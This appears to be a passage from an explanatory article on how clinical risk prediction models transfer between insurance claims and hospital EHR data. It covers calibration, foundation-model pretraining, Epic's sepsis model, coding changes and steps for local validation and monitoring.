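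| | Claims, 2% prevalence | EHR with every stay, 6% prevalence | EHR missing half the stays, 6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded stay | 1,000 | 1,163 | 582 |
| Their true risk | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| People without a recorded stay | 9,000 | 8,837 | 9,418 |
| Their true risk | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

The corrected model predicts 26% for people with a recorded stay and 3.4% for everyone else. Both figures are right if the EHR has every stay. If half the stays are missing, the group without a recorded stay includes many people who were recently in hospital, and the group's true average risk is 4.8%. The model then predicts about 470 outcomes when 600 occur, even though the hospital used the correct prevalence.

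The assumption rarely holds exactly, even with perfect records. In an example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a disease is more common in a second population because all its causes are more common there. For people with a certain risk marker, the true risk rises from 30% to 40%. An uncorrected prediction stays at 30%, while the prevalence correction gives 43%. No method was best in all their simulations, but correcting for prevalence usually helped when the causes of a disease rose and fell together. The researchers think this pattern is probably common.

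### Eleven datasets, and what came later

John and colleagues tested how well models transfer between five claims databases and six EHR databases from North America, Europe and Asia. They built models on one claims database and five EHR databases, then tested them on all eleven. The models predicted dementia within five years, lung cancer within three years and, for people with depression, bipolar disorder within a year of a visit. They compared logistic regression and XGBoost with two types of deep neural network.

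When the researchers tested models on new patients from the same database, no method was significantly better at ranking them by risk. On other databases, the two simpler methods did better. Their advantage came from models built on the four smaller databases, where cases could be scarce; one Korean hospital had only 41 lung cancers. On the two largest databases, which each cover roughly 100 million people, the simple and deep methods performed equally well.

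The design also put the neural networks at a disadvantage. The inputs recorded whether a patient had each diagnosis or drug in the past year, but not the order or dates, and none of the models was pretrained. The published rankings combine all the databases, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses when it moves between claims and EHR data.

*External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* (2022) reports that a dementia score developed on British family doctors' records did worst on three databases, one of which held US claims. But another of the three included the database used to develop the score, so the move to claims can't be the whole explanation.

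More recent results are better for deep learning. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care at 115 hospitals outside the training data. The median AUC was 0.817 for gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, and 0.730 for a neural network. A redesigned network reached 0.824, so the first network's lower score was due to its design rather than to deep learning in general.

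Sun and colleagues, who also developed CATCH-FM, tested whether pretraining on Taiwanese claims helps predict 11 diseases in US patients. They fine-tuned every version of their model on US data, so the test doesn't show how well a model would perform without local training.

| Pretraining data | Mean AUC on US patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion tokens from Taiwan | 0.898 |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
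| 3 billion tokens from Taiwan and 100 million US tokens, repeated 30 times | 0.912 |

Pretraining on claims from Taiwan helped, but a much smaller amount of US data helped more. The largest model, pretrained on data from both countries, had a mean AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.858 for LightGBM.

*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) still describes large performance losses as routine when EHR foundation models move between institutions. But the loss can be small. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, a clinical language model fine-tuned in New York predicted readmissions at a Boston hospital almost as well as a version fine-tuned on the Boston data, with an AUC difference of 0.012.

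### Cancer prediction at Columbia and in All of Us

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested two EHR foundation models, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, on 26 types of cancer. Both did better on data from Columbia University's medical centre than on data from All of Us, which combines EHRs from many sites.

The researchers had pretrained separate versions of the models on each dataset, so this result isn't a failure to transfer. They had about 2.6 million patients for pretraining at Columbia and only 255,000 in All of Us. The All of Us histories were about three times as long, but that evidently didn't make up for the smaller number of patients. A single medical centre may also record care more consistently than many sites do, but the study can't separate that effect from the difference in size.

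Park and colleagues could not fine-tune Stanford's pretrained version of MOTOR directly on Columbia's data, even though both institutions' data can use the OMOP format. They had to train a new version from scratch.

In a simpler model, one of the strongest predictors of breast cancer was a code for a missing breast, even three years before the first recorded cancer diagnosis. Some women with this code had probably had cancer surgery before their EHR first listed the disease. A model that relies on this pattern could do worse at a hospital with more complete histories.

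### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model, but its accuracy varied widely in outside tests, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest figure matches Kamran and colleagues' result for predictions made before treatment, so stricter testing probably explains some of the variation.

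Wong and colleagues used the same method at four health systems and still found AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. They suggest that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to its poor performance. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so an antibiotic order may be a stronger sign of sepsis at one hospital than at another.

Hospitals can retrain the second version on their own patients, and all four health systems did so before the study. It did better than the first version at all four, but nobody tested it without local training, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new design.

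Even after local training, sites needed different score thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than intended. The model was also less accurate at the two sites that were purely academic referral centres, where more of the sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department.

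### Whether claims or EHR models travel better

Claims have an advantage over electronic health records within the United States because providers use the same diagnosis, procedure and drug codes in every state. An insurer can run a claims model nationally without first matching thousands of local test names.

EHR data need more preparation. Mrs Dunn's creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL would be recorded as 124 µmol/L in a British hospital, and 124 would be an impossible value for a model built for mg/dL. Developers can easily catch that error, but differences in workflow are harder to fix. In the study of 115 hospitals, about a third of intensive care stays had no early score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. The redesigned network had an AUC of 0.852 for stays with a score and 0.775 for those without, although the two groups of patients also differed in other ways.

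*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared 48 clinical variables across three intensive care databases. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of the variables had clearly different distributions. Very small differences can be statistically significant in databases this large, but the researchers describe many of the differences as large.

Claims data are not completely uniform either. Payment incentives lead some plans to record more diagnoses than others, and codes differ between countries. There is little direct evidence on whether models built on claims or on health records perform better in new settings. Claims are probably the safer choice for a model that many US insurers will use without retraining. A hospital that can retrain a model on its own patients has less reason to give up the clinical detail in health records.

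### When codes change

A model can also become outdated while still in use at the same site. When US providers switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, for example, the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model that recognised only the old code would have missed diabetes in patients who had only the new code. Conversion tables solve simple cases like this, but many ICD-9 codes have several possible replacements because ICD-10 is more detailed.

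*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* found that the data in MIMIC-IV changed around the time of the switch to new codes, both for patients who died and for those who survived. Treatments and patients also changed over those years, so the new codes may explain only part of the difference.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* distinguishes covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The COVID-19 pandemic caused concept drift in models that forecast how many patients a hospital would have, because people with milder illnesses stayed away.

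### People with little recorded care

A model can be accurate on average and still make serious errors for people with few records. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have very little in its EHR. Among those 200, the model predicts 8 admissions, and 16 occur. Among the other 800, it predicts 88, and 80 occur. Both totals are 96, so the model seems perfectly calibrated, but it predicted only half the actual admissions among patients with few records. Adjusting the overall average would not help, because the average is already right.

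This pattern is plausible, since Kar and colleagues found that patients with less complete EHRs died at twice the rate of others. Checks by age, sex and race may not reveal the problem, so developers should also compare patients by number of recorded visits, months of insurance coverage and whether they have any recent test results.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a more general check. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to measure how closely new patients resemble those used to build a model. In several tests, a model that seemed poor overall performed as well for some groups of patients as it had originally. A hospital could use this check to decide which patients a model suits, without needing the original patients' data.

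### What developers disclose

A hospital or insurer can anticipate many of these problems if it knows what data a developer used. Under TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline that Wong and colleagues followed, researchers should describe their data sources and how they selected patients. The STANDING Together recommendations, which like TRIPOD+AI are not law, were published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* and call for documentation of known or expected changes in the population, medical practice and data collection.

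From January 2025, a US federal rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified EHRs to give users information about the training data and external validation of predictive models they supplied. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing that requirement. The rule did not cover models that insurers build from claims for their own use.

Disclosure also can't make up for a lack of testing. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review, covered 29 studies, only 14 of which included external validation.

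### Testing a model before and after it goes live

Suppose Mrs Dunn's hospital wants to use a readmission model that an insurer trained on claims. It could proceed as follows:

1. Map every input to the hospital's data and note any change in meaning. A dispensed drug might become an order, for example, unless the EHR also receives pharmacy records. Staff should then compare a sample of the extracted data with patients' charts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham, the researchers checked 35 patients' records.

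2. Test discrimination by running the unchanged model on past patients and measuring its AUC. It helps to compare the result with a simple local model based on age and recent admissions. If the insurer's model ranks patients poorly, correcting its average risk won't help, and the hospital will need to retrain or reject it.

3. Recalibrate the predictions on local patients. *Observational cohort study with internal and external validation of a predictive tool*, from 2020, tested a model that predicts which children in an emergency department need admission. At two new sites, its AUCs were 0.76 and 0.75, close to the original 0.78, but it predicted 2.7 and 2.3 times as many admissions as occurred. Multiplying the odds by about 0.30 would correct the average at the first site. Some models need a second adjustment. When *COMBIO* (2026) applied formulas based on laboratory results to new hospitals,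 the calibration slopes were about 0.7, where 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

4. Check subgroups, including patients with few records. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most of the people in the study went home from the emergency department and very few of them had sepsis, which made the overall ranking easier.

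5. Run the model silently on current patients, without showing staff the results. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months, producing a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. A silent run shows whether data arrive in time, and staff can't change the outcomes by responding to the scores.

6. Monitor the inputs, outcomes and calibration after the model goes live. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the Veterans Affairs health system, treated a standardised difference of 0.1 in an input as a large shift. A diagnosis that rose from 40% of patients to 45% would just reach that level. Changes in inputs can show up months before the outcome data are complete.

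A model becomes harder to monitor if its predictions lead to care that prevents the outcome. If follow-up calls prevent half of the readmissions among flagged patients, the model will seem to overestimate their risk. Recalibrating it to match the lower rate could lead the hospital to stop calling patients who still need help, so the hospital should account for who received a call before changing the model.
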